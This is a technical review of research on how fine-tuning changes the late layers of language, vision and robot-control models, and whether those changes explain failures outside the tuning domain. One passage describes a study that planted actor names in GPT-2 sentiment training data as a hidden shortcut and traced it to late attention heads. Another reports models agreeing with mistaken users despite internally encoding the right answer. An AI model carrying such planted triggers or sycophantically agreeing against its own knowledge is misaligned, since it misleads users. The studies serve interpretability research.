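A new head repairs the model whether the old head gave the cue too much weight or the late layers added the cue. To tell these faults apart, researchers have to keep the old head and remove the late layers' contribution. If the score recovers, the late layers were responsible. If a new head on the last layer still fails, the late layers have also erased information, as in the compression view.

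To test this view, one would run a fine-tuned model on labelled text from its fine-tuning domain and a new domain, and compute how much each layer contributes to the correct label's lead over the other labels. If late layers override the middle ones, the middle layers' contributions should stay positive in the new domain while the late layers' contributions turn negative. Replacing the late contributions with their in-domain averages should then restore the correct answers. Deleting them is a rougher test because it also changes the normalisation.

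Kirichenko and colleagues did not make this comparison, but they trained new late layers along with a new head, using the balanced data. On CelebA, the worst-group score was 88.3% with only a new head, 87.2% when the last two layers were also retrained, and 83.0% when the last block of layers was also retrained. Replacing the late layers therefore brought no extra benefit, but the new layers started from random weights and had relatively little training data.

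### Layer contributions in language models

The nearest direct evidence in a fine-tuned language model comes from *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, in which Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge the sentiment of film reviews. They inserted two actors' names into about 0.3% of the training reviews, one only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. Putting the "negative" name into positive test reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84.1% to 54.3%, and putting the "positive" name into negative test reviews lowered it from 69.9% to 33.4%.

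To find the cause, they took each component's activation from a copy of the review with an unrelated name and inserted it into the run with the planted name. They let the replacement affect only the output, not the layers in between, and measured how much one label's lead over the other changed. The effect came mainly from one attention head in the last of GPT-2's 12 layers, with smaller effects from two heads in the layer before. These heads attended to the actor's name and wrote a vector that favoured the associated label.

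Switching off the late attention heads that contributed most to the labels reduced the average drop in accuracy from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with the original names changed by less than a point. The rest of the model could therefore still classify sentiment, but those heads had overridden its classification when a planted name appeared.

This is a clear case of overpowering, but not the kind that the fine-tuning hypothesis describes. The test reviews came from the same domain as the training reviews, and the model learned the sentiment task and the cue in the same round of training. The late layers also didn't produce the error alone, because they used features that the first layer's feed-forward network had added to the name. A layer-by-layer decomposition shows where a contribution enters the score, which may be far from where the model computed it.

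This pattern can appear without fine-tuning. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how many times a letter occurs in a word. The answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than chance, but linear probes on the word's last token recovered the count with over 80% accuracy at most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer widened the probability gap between the model's wrong answer and the right one by about 17 points. The pattern appeared in both the pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions, so a study of domain tuning would need to compare the late layers' contributions with those in the base model.

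The size of this suppression is uncertain. Datta and colleagues measured it only on questions that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer must lead by the end. The gap widens towards the output partly because of that selection. Probe accuracy was also lower at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, than at the word itself. Some of the information may therefore never have reached the position where late layers could suppress it.

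Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used the logit lens on prompts that invite a model to agree with a mistaken user. The signal for the correct answer peaked at 73% of the depth in Gemma-2-2B and at 94% in Mistral-7B, then weakened. In Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the three models, it grew until the last layer, so there was no late override. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that six models handled negated statements best when researchers read the answer from an earlier layer or cut off attention beyond a layer in the second half of the stack. But the paper reports the best result across all the layers tried, so some improvement is likely by chance.

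Much lower layers can also contribute to the wrong answer. *For What Reason?* (2026) decomposed a model's choice between "able" and "unable" in sentences about causes and contrasts. The attention outputs of layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to favour "unable" whichever answer was right. The decision was settled around layer 15, and the higher layers played a passive role.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) found both kinds of failure in Qwen3-0.6B on realistic benchmarks. In some cases the middle layers combined information from the context wrongly, while in others biases that built up in the last third of the layers overrode what the context supported. None of these decompositions compares a domain-tuned model with its base model on text from both inside and outside the tuning domain, a comparison needed to attribute the late contributions to fine-tuning.

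## The view that late-layer change reflects how training works, not what causes failure

A model's late layers can diverge from those of its base model without a new domain that could cause failure or a new task that could displace an old one. Billa continued training BERT-base on its pretraining task, predicting hidden words, with Wikipedia sentences, a kind of text already in its pretraining data. The model's representations still changed five times as much at the last layer as near the bottom of the stack.

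That result suggests that late-layer change and out-of-domain failure are both real, but that the first may not explain the second. Late layers might change most because they receive larger updates or have to produce a new kind of output. The layers that change most also may not be the ones that determine the model's answers.

### Whether late layers simply get larger updates

During training, an error signal travels backwards from the output, and each layer's weights change in response to it. In a residual stream, the signal that reaches layer $\ell$ of $L$ is

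$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x^{(\ell)}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x^{(L)}}\,(I+J_L)(I+J_{L-1})\cdots(I+J_{\ell+1})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $J_k$ describes how what layer $k$ adds responds to its input. If the identity terms $I$ were missing, the signal would fade at every layer with a small $J_k$. The residual stream supplies them, so early layers need not get a weak signal. Most fine-tuning also uses the Adam optimizer or a variant, which divides each weight's average recent gradient by its typical size. This removes much of the effect of gradient size, though weights whose gradients keep changing direction still take smaller steps. Merchant and colleagues' suggestion that optimization explains the BERT pattern therefore needs an experiment.

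Billa ran 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models included transformers, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a recurrent network). All the runs used sentences from Wikipedia, but their training objectives differed. Some models predicted hidden or next words, and some filled in missing stretches of text. Others trained on SimCSE or Barlow Twins, two *contrastive* objectives that reward a model for giving similar vectors to two versions of the same sentence. For each run, Billa measured how much the model had changed at seven depths and fitted a straight line to the results. A positive slope means the change increases towards the output.

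The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with ordinary training, on both Procrustes distance and CKA. The exception was a model for computer code, with a slope of −0.03. Two of the five training set-ups make a positive slope more likely by design, since one froze the bottom half of the layers and the other gave later layers a higher learning rate. But the slope was also positive when every layer had the same learning rate.

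### Giving every layer the same size of step

To test the effect of update size, Billa rescaled each layer's update $\Delta W_\ell$ after every training step:

$$W_\ell \leftarrow W_\ell + \tau\,\frac{\lVert W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert \Delta W_\ell\rVert}\,\Delta W_\ell, \qquad \tau = 0.001$$

Every layer then moves by 0.1% of the size of its own weights. Suppose an early and a late layer both have weights of size 100, and the optimizer computes updates of size 0.02 and 0.5. The control scales the first up to 0.1 and the second down to 0.1 without changing their directions. If larger updates fully explained the slope, it should disappear.

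It did in some models. The table shows the slope under ordinary training and with equal steps. In *sequential* blocks, the feed-forward network reads the stream after attention has added to it. In *parallel* blocks, attention and the feed-forward network read the same stream, and the model adds their outputs together.

| Model | Blocks | Hidden or next words | Missing stretches | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
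|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.33 → −0.23 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.85 → −0.01 | 0.65 → 0.38 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.42 → −0.11 | 0.28 → −0.24 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.15 | 0.28 → −0.16 |

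Billa counts the slope as persisting in 10 of 12 cases for sequential models and 2 of 8 for parallel ones, treating Pythia's 0.02 as a collapse. Equalising update size made little difference in BERT, so update size can't be the main cause there.

The split between block types did not hold in larger models. For next-word prediction, Pythia's equal-step slope rose from about 0 at 160 million parameters to +0.265 at 1.4 billion, while OPT's fell from +0.296 at 125 million to +0.099 at 1.3 billion. Compared with ordinary training, equal steps made the larger Pythia model's slope steeper but cut the larger OPT model's by more than half. Two sizes per family are too few to show what happens in much larger models.

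Besides removing a bias, the control has side effects. With contrastive objectives, the early layers of left-to-right models get almost no gradient, and scaling a tiny update up to full size mostly amplifies noise. Because the steps never shrink, a run of 15,625 steps also covers a total distance of more than 15 times the size of the weights, though many steps cancel out. Billa chose $\tau$ to make the overall change comparable to that of ordinary training, but Pythia-160m changed far more. At 10%, 40% and 100% of its depth, ordinary next-word training moved its representations by 0.11, 0.09 and 0.28, compared with 0.37, 0.96 and 0.48 for equal steps. The slope of zero comes from fitting a line to changes that rise and then fall with depth, so it does not mean that all the layers changed equally.

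A surviving slope is ambiguous too. Billa reads it as evidence of depth structure in the model itself, but it could also come from changes accumulating as an input passes through the layers. Suppose each of 12 layers adds an unrelated disturbance of the same size to a stream that stays the same size. The total grows with the square root of depth, so the last layer ends up about 3.5 times as far from the base model as the first, even though every layer added the same amount. Equal steps do not remove this build-up. Pythia's hump shows that later layers can also reduce a difference that arose lower down, so the build-up isn't inevitable.

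Architecture affects how concentrated the change is. On CKA, averaged over objectives and training set-ups, the last of the seven measured depths accounts for 41% of the total change in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia, 98% in GPT-2 and 100% in OPT. The GPT-2 and OPT figures are probably too high. On Procrustes distance, the last depth's share in the ordinary next-word runs is about 62% for GPT-2 and 56% for OPT. CKA can miss most changes when a few directions dominate a representation, which may be happening below the last layer in these two models.

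If late-layer change causes out-of-domain failure, models with more concentrated change should fail more often in new domains, all else being equal. Billa did not measure out-of-domain accuracy, so the runs can't test this. They also included no instruction tuning. Only seven models went through the equal-step control, and the two largest did so only on next-word prediction. The model families differ in pretraining data as well as block type, so block type may not explain the results. Equal steps in the weights may also have different effects on what each layer computes.

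### Late layers have to produce the new output

The slope varied a great deal with the training objective, even when the text, and therefore the domain, stayed the same. For BERT-base it averaged 0.26 when the model predicted hidden words and 1.09 when it judged whether one sentence follows another. BERT had learned both tasks in pretraining, but its existing output head for the second task labelled 88% of Billa's sentence pairs as consecutive, when only half were. Nearly every training example therefore pushed the model in the same direction, and Billa attributes the steep slope to correcting this bias.

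More generally, the slope tended to be steeper when the new objective was further from the pretraining objective. Billa measured that distance before fine-tuning by comparing the gradients that the two objectives produce at the last layer. The relationship was positive in eight of nine models, or in all nine with a different distance measure. Each model had only four or five objectives, so the individual correlations are weak evidence, but their agreement across models is stronger evidence.

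Translation lets researchers examine a model's input and output separately, because the model reads one language and writes another. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to translate between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. They trained each copy in a single direction on 5 to 10 million sentence pairs, and computed CKA separately on the source sentence and the translation. The table gives the ranges across the four languages after layer 36, the last layer.

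| Direction | Part of the text | Tuned copy against base model | Tuned copies against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| From English | English source | 0.59–0.61 | 0.95–0.97 |
| From English | Translation | 0.15–0.29 | 0.10–0.25 |
| Into English | Source | 0.43–0.55 | 0.43–0.62 |
| Into English | English translation | 0.69–0.82 | 0.78–0.89 |

The copies that translate from English stay nearly identical to one another on the text they all read, but differ sharply on the text they write. On the translation, their similarity to the base model is still between about 0.85 and 0.88 one layer before the end, then drops most sharply at the last layer. The copies that all write English change much less at that layer. One would expect this if the last layer changes mainly because it has to select tokens in a new language.

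On English source text, all four copies moved away from the base model in much the same way, so they are similar to one another but have a CKA of only about 0.6 with the base model. This change in the output of layer 36 is sizeable, but it can't affect the translation. When a later token attends to a source token in layer 36, it uses the source token's vector from before that layer. Only the output head uses the vector from after layer 36, and it does so to predict the next word of the source sentence, which the model already has.

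The output form also determines how much a disturbance matters. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied robot-control models that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. One, OpenVLA, has 7 billion parameters and encodes each movement as a series of seven tokens, each standing for one of 256 numbered bins. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, has the same kind of language model but a new head that outputs continuous numbers.

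Grant and colleagues inserted a sparse autoencoder into each model. This small network rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active features, so the layers above it receive a slightly inaccurate copy. In OpenVLA, the copies captured 87% to 96% of the variance, but the robot failed every task unless the copy was in the last layer. OpenVLA-OFT could still do its tasks, with 99.2% success in one test. Grant and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's failures to small errors that select the wrong action bin and then compound from token to token, an effect that a layer's similarity score does not measure.

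### Change is a poor guide to importance

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compares the layers that change most with those that matter most for the task. The researchers fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on two datasets each for sentiment, question answering and English-to-French translation. They measured change with CKA and the shift in each layer's attention patterns, and importance with *edge attribution patching*.

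This method treats the model as a network of components, such as attention heads and feed-forward networks. An *edge* runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. To score the edges, the researchers make a corrupted copy of each input without the information the task needs, for instance by replacing "tedious" in a film review with a mask token. They run the model on both versions and record what each component sends to the others. They also compute how sensitive the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer is to each component's input. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

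$$S_{u\to v} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{M}(x)\cdot\Delta a_v(x)\right]\right|$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the lead, $a_v$ is the input to $v$, and $\Delta a_v$ is the part of the difference between the original and corrupted inputs to $v$ that comes from $u$. If that difference is (0.5, −0.2) and the sensitivity is (2, 1), the estimated effect on the lead is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The direct way to find the effect is to swap in the corrupted signal and rerun the model, once for every edge. Attribution patching estimates all the edges from one run on each version and one backward pass.

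The researchers kept the 400 highest-scoring edges for each task and added up the scores in each layer. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, and many contributed almost nothing. CKA showed the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the stack. The paper describes importance as largely uncorrelated with where the largest changes occur, but gives no correlation coefficient. Its most direct comparison is between importance and shifts in attention patterns, which differ from changes in the residual stream.

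Attribution patching can misestimate effects because it assumes that the effect of a signal is proportional to its size. Suppose a component's output equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. If the original input is 3, a small change has no effect, so the estimate is zero, even though removing the input would lower the output by 1. The method also averages scores across inputs before taking the absolute value, so an edge that helps on half the inputs and hurts equally on the other half scores zero.

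The absolute value also matters for the override hypothesis, because an edge that consistently pushes towards the wrong answer scores as high as one that pushes equally hard towards the right one. And because the researchers scored each edge on the task's own data, a layer with no importance on film reviews could still determine the answer on patients' comments.

They checked the method in three ways. Keeping only the top 400 edges preserved at least 90% of performance. Replacing the signals on those edges with corrupted ones lowered performance by 79% to 86%, while corrupting 400 random edges lowered it by 44% to 67%. Corrupting the random edges did more than half as much damage, even though a model has many thousands of edges and a random 400 should include very few of the important ones. Importance may therefore be less concentrated than the scores suggest. In the third check, on GPT-2,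 the researchers replaced the mask token with a different word, and the ranking of edges stayed fairly similar, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.72.

In an independent test of whether the layers that change most also matter most, Billa placed LoRA adapters either in the most-changed layers or in the same number of random layers, with equal numbers of trainable weights. In BERT, the random layers gave a lower loss on hidden words (2.31 against 2.44) and a marginally lower one on consecutive sentences, while the most-changed layers did better on SimCSE. In Mamba, where change is more concentrated, the most-changed layers did better in five of six comparisons. Spreading smaller adapters over all the layers usually worked best. Each setting was run only twice, but the results give little reason to treat how much a layer changes as a measure of its value to the task.

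Harm to other tasks seems to depend more on which components they share with the tuned task. *Decoupling* tested models on tasks very different from their tuning task, such as translation after tuning on sentiment. Performance usually fell, and it fell further when the two tasks shared more high-scoring edges. *Decoupling* then froze the shared components and fine-tuned the rest. Performance on the other task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine reported cases, by 2% to 84%.

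This evidence is stronger than the correlation because it comes from an intervention. But the test compared freezing these components with ordinary fine-tuning, not with freezing an equal number of others. Freezing almost any component limits how much a model can change, and a model that learns less may also forget less. The components were also chosen by their role in the two tasks, not by their depth, so the test doesn't show whether protecting the late layers would have helped.

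### Why a by-product of training can still do harm

The deflationary arguments remove a reason for suspecting the late layers, but even if update size fully explained why those layers change, the change could still cause failure. In the invented classifier described earlier, the late layers contributed −3 to the right label's lead on patients' comments, which reversed the answer. They would have done so whether the −3 came from large updates, a new output format or something specific to film reviews.

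The translation models show that a change in output can be both unsurprising and destructive. Gain and colleagues tested each copy on the languages it had not been tuned on. The table gives chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's character sequences match those of a reference translation.

| Model | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, into English | 43.3 | 39.1 | 21.3 | 24.8 |
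| Tuned on Hindi into English | 62.2 | 45.4 | 15.4 | 23.0 |
| Base model, from English | 28.0 | 23.5 | 24.1 | 15.8 |
| Tuned on English into Hindi | 54.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Reading a different language is something like a change of domain, since only the input changes. The copy tuned to write English did better than the base model on Bengali but worse on Tamil. Writing a different language changes the task, and the copy tuned to write Hindi lost almost all of the base model's ability to do this. It probably writes Hindi whatever language the prompt asks for. A copy tuned to write German scored 21 when asked for French, which uses nearly the same alphabet, but only 0.7 when asked for Arabic.

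These scores don't show which layers are at fault, but an experiment on merged models points to the late ones. Gain and colleagues combined the weights of the four copies that translate from English, to get a single model that could write all four languages. With the best of four merging methods, the average score was 23.7, hardly above the base model's 22.9. Restoring the last five layers from the copy tuned for the required language raised it to 36.4, while restoring five randomly chosen earlier layers raised it only to about 25. The individual copies averaged 51.6, so restoring the last five layers closed a little under half of the gap between the merged model and the individual copies. The damage came from blending incompatible late layers, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do, but it was greatest in the layers that had changed to produce a new output.

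The robot experiments are closer to a change of domain, because the task stays the same while the layout of the scene changes. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which π0.5, a robot-control model that usually succeeds over 90% of the time, succeeded at most 38% of the time when the objects were moved slightly. π0.5 generates its movements in a separate stack of 18 layers. The researchers recorded the activations of the last two layers during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. The robot followed the recorded path 99.6% of the time. On a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recorded task. With the recorded activations inserted, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

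They conclude that the model stores a path in fixed coordinates instead of a plan to reach a particular object, and that this explains its brittleness. The first claim is well supported, at least for these late layers, but the second is less secure. The inserted activations replaced nearly all of the action head's input, so the robot was almost bound to repeat the old movement. Without the insertion, the same arm reached for the object in its new position, so the lower layers had evidently encoded that position and the late layers had used it.

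Billa's control could help settle whether concentrating change in late layers is itself harmful. An experimenter could fine-tune the same model on film reviews with ordinary steps and with equal steps, stop both runs at the same accuracy on film reviews, and test both on patients' comments. If this concentration is harmful, the equal-step model should do better, unless its early layers change so much that they lose useful features. Pythia's large mid-depth changes show that this is a real risk, so the step size would have to be much smaller than Billa's.

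## What happens when layers are frozen, restored or swapped

Late layers could differ greatly from the base model's under any of the four explanations, so researchers can't use similarity scores to distinguish between them, but interventions can help. Suppose a sentiment model fine-tuned on film reviews does badly on patients' comments. Researchers could restore its late layers to their pre-fine-tuning weights, restore its earlier layers instead, or leave every layer unchanged and retrain only the output head on labelled comments. The table shows how each intervention should affect performance on patients' comments under each explanation.

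| Explanation | Restore the late layers | Restore the earlier layers | Retrain only the output head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late layers compress away information | Large gain | Little change | Small gain |
| New training damages shared features | Gain only if the damage is late | Gain if the damage is early | Partial gain |
| Late contributions outweigh surviving knowledge | Large gain | Little change | Large gain |
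| Late change is a by-product of training | Little change | Depends on the real cause | Depends on the real cause |

The compression and outweighing views differ only on the effect of retraining the head. Retraining it recovered much of the accuracy lost to misleading cues, but far less of the accuracy lost on drawings and paintings.

Restoring the late layers also removes some of what the model learned during fine-tuning. In a BERT classifier, the new head then receives representations unlike those it was trained on. The test is easier to interpret in models that keep their pretrained head, such as CLIP or a language model that answers in words.

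### Parts that no longer fit together

A restored layer receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, because the layers below it have changed, so accuracy can fall even if neither model has lost any task knowledge. Suppose the lower half of the base model outputs +1 for a favourable comment and −1 for an unfavourable one, and the upper half passes the number to the head. During fine-tuning, the lower half switches the signs and the upper half learns to switch them back. Both models classify every comment correctly, but a hybrid with the lower half of one and the upper half of the other gets every comment wrong. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so it is unlikely to reverse a feature this completely, but smaller changes in a feature's direction or size could cause a milder version of the problem.

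Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured how much a tuned model's late layers depend on its own lower layers. Let $U$ be the layers below a cut and $L$ those above it, taken from either the base model ($B$) or the tuned one ($T$). Zhou found the first point at which the two models would choose different next tokens. For all four combinations of parts, Zhou then computed $Y(U,L)$, the lead in logits of the tuned model's token over the base model's. Inserting the tuned late layers changes this lead by $\Delta_B$ if the lower layers come from the base model and by $\Delta_T$ if they come from the tuned one:

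$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B,L_T)-Y(U_B,L_B), \qquad \Delta_T = Y(U_T,L_T)-Y(U_T,L_B)$$

$$C = \Delta_T - \Delta_B$$

The interaction $C$ is near zero when the tuned late layers have the same effect with either set of lower layers, and positive when they have more effect with the tuned lower layers than with the base ones. In the sign-flipping example, $Y$ is the right answer's lead. The two whole models each score +1 and the two hybrids each score −1, so $\Delta_B$ is −2, $\Delta_T$ is +2 and $C$ is 4.

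Zhou cut Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19 of 32 and compared it with models trained from it. Most of these were already released, but Zhou trained two as controls, one on code and one on biomedical text. The table shows some of the interactions, in logits.

| Further training | 1,400 mixed prompts | Prompts from the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (OpenMath2) | −0.54 | −0.15 |
| Code | −0.002 | +0.03 |
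| Biomedical text | +0.02 | +0.28 |
| Instructions (Meta's own version) | +1.57 | – |
| Instructions (final version of Tulu) | +2.20 | – |

OpenMath2's late layers raised the lead on mathematics prompts by 3.43 logits when placed after the base model's lower layers and by 3.28 after their own, so they had learned something substantial that hardly depended on matching lower layers. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the instruction-tuned late layers added only 0.76 logits after the base model's lower layers, compared with 2.44 after their own. Swaps therefore seem riskier to interpret in instruction-tuned models than in some models tuned to a domain.

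The code and biomedical controls are weaker evidence for this than OpenMath2, because their training improved prediction of held-out text from their domains by less than 5%. If their late layers had learned little, $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_T$ would both be small, and so would the difference between them.

What a model learns can affect the interaction even when its answers stay the same. Zhou fine-tuned models to give identical answers in formats such as JSON, but requested the format either in ordinary words or with a made-up code such as "::DAX::". Using codes raised the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. This may be because the lower layers have to learn what the code means before the late layers can act on it.

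A positive interaction can thus reflect useful new computation in the lower layers as well as a mismatch. Zhou ruled out one simple kind of mismatch by rotating the two models' representations into alignment, which changed the average interaction only from 1.609 to 1.615. But a rotation can't correct more complicated mismatches.

Zhou's experiment measured preferences between tokens, not accuracy in a new domain, but the same four combinations could test the override hypothesis on labelled comments from patients, with $Y$ as the correct label's lead. If the tuned late layers override useful knowledge, $\Delta_T$ should be negative. A negative value would be strong evidence, because mismatch would normally push $\Delta_T$ up by making the base model's late layers perform worse on the tuned model's representations. A negative $\Delta_B$ would be much weaker evidence, since mismatch alone could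 produce it.

Restoring part of a model can also understate how much that part learned. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP to classify charts, which raised accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. Returning the attention value and output matrices to their pretrained weights left accuracy at 98.5%. But a model that kept *only* the changes to those matrices scored 82.2%, which is about 81% of the full gain. Other components had learned much the same thing. Likewise, removing a layer that holds useful knowledge or does harm may make no difference if other layers duplicate what it does.

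### Restoring layers in image models

The most direct comparison between early and late layers comes from Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*. They fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder on each of eight classification tasks and tested it on the other seven. After fine-tuning, they kept only a fraction $\lambda_\ell$ of the weight change in layer $\ell$ of $L$:

$$\lambda_\ell = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\ell-1}{L-1}$$

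With 12 layers and $\gamma = 0$, layer 1 returns to its pretrained weights, layer 7 keeps 55% of its change from fine-tuning, and layer 12 keeps all of its change. A reverse test shrinks the late layers' changes most.

| Model | Task it trained on | Other seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.5% | 38.0% |
| Fine-tuned, with early changes shrunk | 90.3% | 48.0% |

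Shrinking the early layers' changes recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy and cost almost nothing on the new task. Shrinking the late layers' changes recovered less accuracy on the other tasks and lowered accuracy on the new one significantly. If the late layers had been discarding or outvoting what the other tasks needed, they should have gone on doing so with their changes in place. The result fits damage to shared features in the lower layers better. (The late layers may still have done some harm, since restoring the lower layers also changes what the late layers receive.)

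The other tasks had different categories, so this is more a test of forgetting across tasks than of a new domain. In a second experiment that stayed closer to the original task, Wang and colleagues took 70 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested them on five shifted datasets, including sketches and other renditions. They halved the change that fine-tuning had made to the first layer, kept all of the last layer's change, and scaled the changes in between accordingly. Accuracy rose on ImageNet and, on average, on the shifted datasets. Mixing the resulting weights with the pretrained ones also balanced the two accuracies better than ordinary weight averaging, which shrinks every layer's change equally.

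So out-of-domain accuracy rose without the last layer being restored at all. But the main comparison was with shrinking every layer equally, so it doesn't show how restoring only the late layers would have affected accuracy on sketches.

Ramasesh and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they reset layers in convolutional networks, but the lower layers of those networks had changed little, so there was little to repair. CLIP's early layers had evidently changed enough for restoring them to make a difference. Where restoration helps may depend on which layers a particular round of training damaged.

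Changing only the later parts of a network can also seriously harm its performance. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) examined an object detector after fine-tuning on a narrow set of categories. Full fine-tuning lowered its performance outside that set by 30.1 points. Freezing the backbone, the large network that extracts image features, and training later parts lowered it by 37.0 points. Since the backbone's weights stayed fixed, most of the loss presumably arose after it. However, giving a detector new categories is closer to changing its task than to applying the same task in a new domain, and a detector's later parts are not equivalent to a transformer's late layers.

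### Swapping blocks between language models

Swapping layers between a base language model and its tuned version has had much smaller effects. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 through layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94.

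Zhao and colleagues replaced blocks of layers in one version of a model with the same blocks from the other version, in both directions. In OLMo2-13B, swapping the first 20% of layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, by 0.001. Swapping the last 20% lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. They report a similar pattern for other models and benchmarks, but these three differences are all smaller than the standard error of a single accuracy score, which is about 0.004 on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. Comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise.

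They conclude that most forgetting happens in the top layers because new information overwrites old features there. The swaps don't establish this. If the base model's late layers still held knowledge that the tuned ones had lost, restoring them should have helped. Zhao and colleagues suggest that late layers depend more on their neighbours. That could hide such a benefit, but it would also mean that the swap isn't evidence of overwriting. They tested the models on general benchmarks and didn't compare a fine-tuning domain with a new one.

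Restoring layers has larger effects on the variety of a chat model's answers. When asked to name a national park in the United States, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B mostly answers "Yellowstone". In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) returned blocks of layers in chat models to their pretrained weights. After they restored six middle layers, Llama also named Acadia, the Everglades and other parks.

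They asked 40 questions of this kind, 128 times each. *Coverage* is the share of the listed correct answers that a model gave at least once. Each of the three blocks contains 6 of the 32 layers in Llama and 11 of the 42 in Gemma-2-9B.

| Restored block | Llama, answers correct | Llama, coverage | Gemma, answers correct | Gemma, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.4% | 99.4% | 9.6% |
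| Earliest | 97.0% | 20.1% | 99.2% | 9.4% |
| Middle | 96.8% | 46.1% | 97.8% | 30.7% |
| Latest | 90.1% | 27.4% | 95.1% | 23.0% |

(The results for a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, are hard to interpret. It has 28 layers, so the chosen block, layers 12 to 27 counting from zero, should be identical to the latest block of the same size. Yet 97.8% of answers were correct with one and 69.5% with the other.)

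The tuned model clearly retained some of the missing answers, because making Llama's sampling more random, without restoring any layers, raised coverage to 32.9%. Restoring the last layers also raised coverage, so they probably helped suppress the alternatives, but restoring the middle layers worked better and caused fewer errors. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the middle layers, because Zhang and colleagues chose that block by searching for the one that gave the most varied valid answers when a model had to pick random digits or letters, while the early and late blocks were simply the first and last layers.

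These were ordinary questions for a chat model, so the experiment is evidence about suppressed alternatives, not about failure in a new domain. A second test used school mathematics problems that the tuned model had got wrong. Restoring the middle block raised Llama's accuracy on a single attempt from 4.5% to 15.4%. Because the problems were selected for the tuned model's failures, almost any altered copy of it would look better on them. The fairer comparison is with averaging the pretrained and tuned weights, which gave 13.6%.

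### Combining layers across languages

Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing the same task on a different kind of input. They fine-tuned some copies of Llama 3.1 8B on English mathematics problems and others on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese, with no mathematics. They then replaced up to five layers at the bottom of a mathematics model and up to two at the top with layers from a model fine-tuned in one of the other languages. In some versions, they averaged the two models' weights in a few layers at each boundary between the swapped and original layers.

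The table shows accuracy on translated school mathematics problems. Each trained model's score is an average over three copies, and each combined score is an average over nine pairs.

| Language | Base model | Language model | Mathematics model | Combined layers, standard setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 |
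| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.5 |

The combination beat the mathematics model in Swahili and Telugu but did worse in Bengali and Japanese. In Swahili, it performed about as well as a model trained on both datasets together, which averaged 32.1. In English, the combination scored 64.7, while the mathematics model averaged 66.2.

Before combining the models, Bandarkar and colleagues reset the first five and last two layers of the mathematics models to their pretrained weights, and the models kept their gains in mathematics. The changes to those layers were therefore unnecessary for the new skill, though they may still have contained some of it, given the CLIP result on charts.

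The replacement layers came from a model trained on Swahili, so they added new abilities. The gains in Swahili therefore don't show that the mathematics model's late layers were harmful. Some effective versions used no top layers directly from the Swahili model, which suggests that replacing the bottom layers mattered more. A clearer test would be to put the *base* model's top layers into the mathematics model and measure its accuracy in Swahili.

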